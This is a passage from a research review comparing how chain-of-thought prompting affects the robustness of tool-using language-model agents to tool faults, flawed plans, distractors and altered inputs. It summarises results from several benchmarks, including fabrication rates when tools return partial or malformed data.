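The instruction to reason helped two models, hurt four and left one unchanged. Based on the spread across models, the average effect has a margin of error of about ±3.3 points, so it could be a small benefit or a small loss. Reasoning in the baseline runs doesn't explain the result. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) can reason without an instruction and may have done so in those runs, but the average difference for the other four is only 0.2 points.

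The four prompts differ in how much information they contain. The baseline gives only the essentials of the task, and the chain-of-thought version adds instructions to reason. The optimal version adds a detailed plan calculated with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when their results are partly random. For the restaurant booking, a baseline prompt might ask for a table that suits tomorrow's weather, while an optimal one would also include an instruction to fetch the forecast before booking.

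The 11-point lead of the optimal prompts therefore measures the value of a ready-made plan. It doesn't show that planning works better than reasoning. The fair comparison for reasoning is with the baseline.

Flawed prompts contain a plan with deliberate errors, such as steps in the wrong order, missing steps or misused tools. Models given these prompts still scored about 3 points above the baseline on average, so even a faulty plan seems to help. But the effect of the errors varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini fell only from 67.7 to 62.2 percent when its plan was flawed, while Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 60.1 to 20.0. If the published averages cover the same seven models, the six models other than Gemini-2.5-Flash lost only about 2.5 points on average.

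None of the four prompts combines a flawed plan with an instruction to reason, so they don't test whether reasoning helps an agent catch a bad instruction. That question matters to anyone whose agent follows a written procedure. Tools can also fail under every prompt, so the baseline and chain-of-thought scores both measure performance with faults, and there are no fault-free scores to show how much the faults lowered either one.

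These results agree better with those of Kaynar and colleagues than they first appear to, because both experiments found that reasoning made no detectable difference to success when tools failed. The benefit that Kaynar and colleagues found was in what the failures were like.

### Reasoning without tools

An agent that reasons without tools can outperform one that calls them. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared the two on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model solved the problems either by chain-of-thought alone or with a calculator that it could use only through formal tool calls. They tested each problem in its base form and in four altered forms: with background on the same topic, with similar but irrelevant people or things, with hedging words such as "reportedly", and with paraphrased facts.

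Reasoning alone scored higher in every case, with overall leads of 14 to 33 points. Comparing the paper's scores on the base form with the average of the four altered forms suggests that this isn't a weakness of tool use amid distractors, although the paper presents it as one. A negative drop means that the score rose.

| Model | Reasoning alone: base → altered (%) | Drop (points) | With calculator: base → altered (%) | Drop (points) |
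|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.2 → 90.1 | 3.1 | 75.4 → 76.9 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.0 → 84.1 | 7.0 | 51.2 → 52.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 → 90.8 | 3.3 | 77.6 → 75.3 | 2.3 |

The distractors hurt all three models more when they reasoned without tools than when they used the calculator, though for Qwen3-32B the two drops differ by only a point, which could easily be chance. All three models already did worse with the calculator on the base problems, and by a wider margin than on the problems with distractors, so the distractors don't explain why the calculator is a handicap.

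This doesn't show that reasoning makes agents fragile either. An agent that fails half the base problems for some other reason has fewer successes that a distractor could turn into failures.

To find that other reason, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time. Qwen3-4B solved 85.4 percent of all the problems by reasoning alone and 84.8 percent when it also had to use the formatting of a tool-calling prompt. Its score fell to 30.6 percent with tool calls that returned nothing useful and recovered to 52.1 percent with the real calculator. The researchers call the loss from the calling procedure the "tool-use tax". The size of the tax is doubtful, because the test with useless tool calls both adds a procedure and gives the model a faulty tool to rely on. The net loss of 33 points between reasoning alone and using the real calculator doesn't depend on that test and is easier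 to trust.

The study varies whether the model has tools and how it must write its output, while a test of chain-of-thought prompting would keep both fixed. Its problems also contain every fact the model needs. An agent asked for tomorrow's temperature in Paris, by contrast, can't get it by reasoning and has to call the weather service, whatever overhead the call adds. In the study, reasoning alone also solved 90 to 95 percent of the GSM8K problems that the working calculator turned from wrong to right. On HotpotQA, where the tools search for evidence, reasoning alone led by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

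In a more relevant attempted repair, Zhang and colleagues trained a small program that decides, when the agent is about to answer, whether it should first take another step with the tools. This raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6 to 69.1 percent on a held-out set of mathematics problems. Adding a written reflection after each use of the calculator raised it further, to 74.9 percent, but added almost nothing for Qwen3-32B. On HotpotQA, compared with the program alone, adding reflection lowered the two Qwen models' scores by less than a point and raised GPT-4.1-mini's by about one. Reflection on returned results may therefore help small models that handle tools badly, but these scores combine the base and altered problems, so they don't show how much performance drops when the problems are altered.

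### Whether the content of the reasoning matters

When an agent does better with reasoning, the cause may be the extra computation rather than the content of the reasoning. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, proposes a way to separate the two effects. The method measures groundedness, meaning whether the evidence supports the final answer. It holds the evidence fixed and compares answers produced with visible reasoning, without it, and after deliberately edited reasoning.

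In the Paris task, the agent would already have the record, with a current temperature of 12 and a forecast of 17. Its reasoning would identify 17 as tomorrow's value in one version and 12 in an edited version. If the agent answers 17 either way, the reasoning did not affect its answer, but if it answers 12 after the edit, its answer depends on the reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong.

The abstract describes this comparison but gives no result, so the paper offers a design rather than evidence for or against reasoning. The comparison would usefully add to the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, because it could show whether the agents fabricated less because they remarked on incomplete data or merely because they wrote something first. Since the evidence is fixed, the agent can't fetch a suspicious value again, so the design can't measure recovery. Groundedness also differs from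 correctness, since an answer of 27 degrees is grounded even if the weather service returned 27 by mistake.

### Comparisons between formats and models

Larger test suites contain much data on agents that reason, but little of it isolates the effect of reasoning. Zhang and Guo ran each of their ten models in both the chain-of-thought and ReAct formats. Models write out intermediate thoughts in both formats, so equal sensitivity to rewording would show only that ReAct's extra fields don't matter much. Reasoning could be reducing that sensitivity in both formats, increasing it in both or having no effect. A third format in which the models answer directly would have made this one of the largest available tests of how reasoning affects sensitivity to rewording.

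*ReliabilityBench* found that tool faults lowered performance slightly more for Reflexion agents than for ReAct agents, which write less. With only 20 tasks, that difference could easily be chance. Both formats again include reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how agents would do without it.

Comparisons between models introduce more confounding factors. The 21 models tested by Zhou and colleagues include three reasoning models: OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3.5-9B. Every model in the study lost at least 32 points when tool metadata changed, so reasoning did not fully protect these three. Losses for o4-mini were close to average with added tools and with runtime errors, and smaller than average with altered metadata. But o4-mini also differs from the other models in its developer, training and probably size, so these results can't be attributed to reasoning.

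Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters with its reasoning mode turned off. Running the same models again with the mode turned on would properly test the effect of reasoning, because it would give scores on clean and altered inputs under both settings with identical weights. The evaluation has 3,721 single-turn tasks, so this would take little compute compared with most agent experiments.

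The overall averages in *AgentNoiseBench* combine runs with and without a reasoning mode, so they don't show its effect. For each model that ran in both settings, the useful comparison is between its performance drop with reasoning and its drop without.

More reasoning may also do harm. *The Reasoning Trap* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for users of the Codex coding agent, reports others' finding that higher reasoning effort increases tool hallucination, in which an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist or the wrong one. Because this is a practitioner's summary of other people's research, it's better treated as a reason to count such calls than as evidence of how common they are. The count matters most in tests with renamed or missing tools, where an agent that infers a plausible name will call a tool that isn't on the list.

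### Results by type of input change

The table sorts the direct comparisons by what changed. "Untested" means that no experiment described here compared the same agent with and without written reasoning under that change. The first row comes from Romanou and colleagues' test on ordinary questions, which used no tools. It is the only row in which the experiment measured a drop.

There is no row in the table where chain-of-thought prompting hurt performance, but an average can hide harm to individual models. Llama-3.3-70B scored 4.2 points lower with the chain-of-thought prompt in *ResiliBench*, so developers who use that model have reason to take seriously that the prompt may hurt its performance.

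| Input change | Effect of written reasoning | Evidence | Smaller drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing small words and extra spaces, without tools | Help, but very little | Drop of 2.38 points instead of 2.79 for Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, by 0.41 points |
| Altered requests to a tool-using agent | No detectable effect | 21 of 30 solved with and without a prompt about arguments, in *ToolRobustBench* | Not measured |
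| Irrelevant text added to a tool-using agent's request | Untested on its own | The tool-use tax study compared reasoning alone with tool use | Not measured |
| Renamed tools, changed schemas or added tools | Untested | Only comparisons between different models | Not measured |
| Flawed plans or procedures | Untested | Ao and colleagues tested flawed plans without a separate reasoning condition | Not measured |
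| Tools that fail at random | No detectable effect on success | 50.8 percent solved with a chain-of-thought prompt, 51.4 without | Not measured |
| Partial data | Help: fewer false answers | Fabrication of 38 percent with reasoning and 52 without, from Kaynar and colleagues | Not measured |
| Malformed output | Help: fewer false answers | Fabrication of 16 percent with reasoning and 28 without, in the same experiment | Not measured |
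| Explicit errors, such as timeouts and denied permissions | Help: fewer false answers | Fabrication lower with reasoning for every fault in the same experiment | Not measured |
| Correct data in a new layout | Untested | None | Not measured |
| Stale or false values | Untested | None | Not measured |
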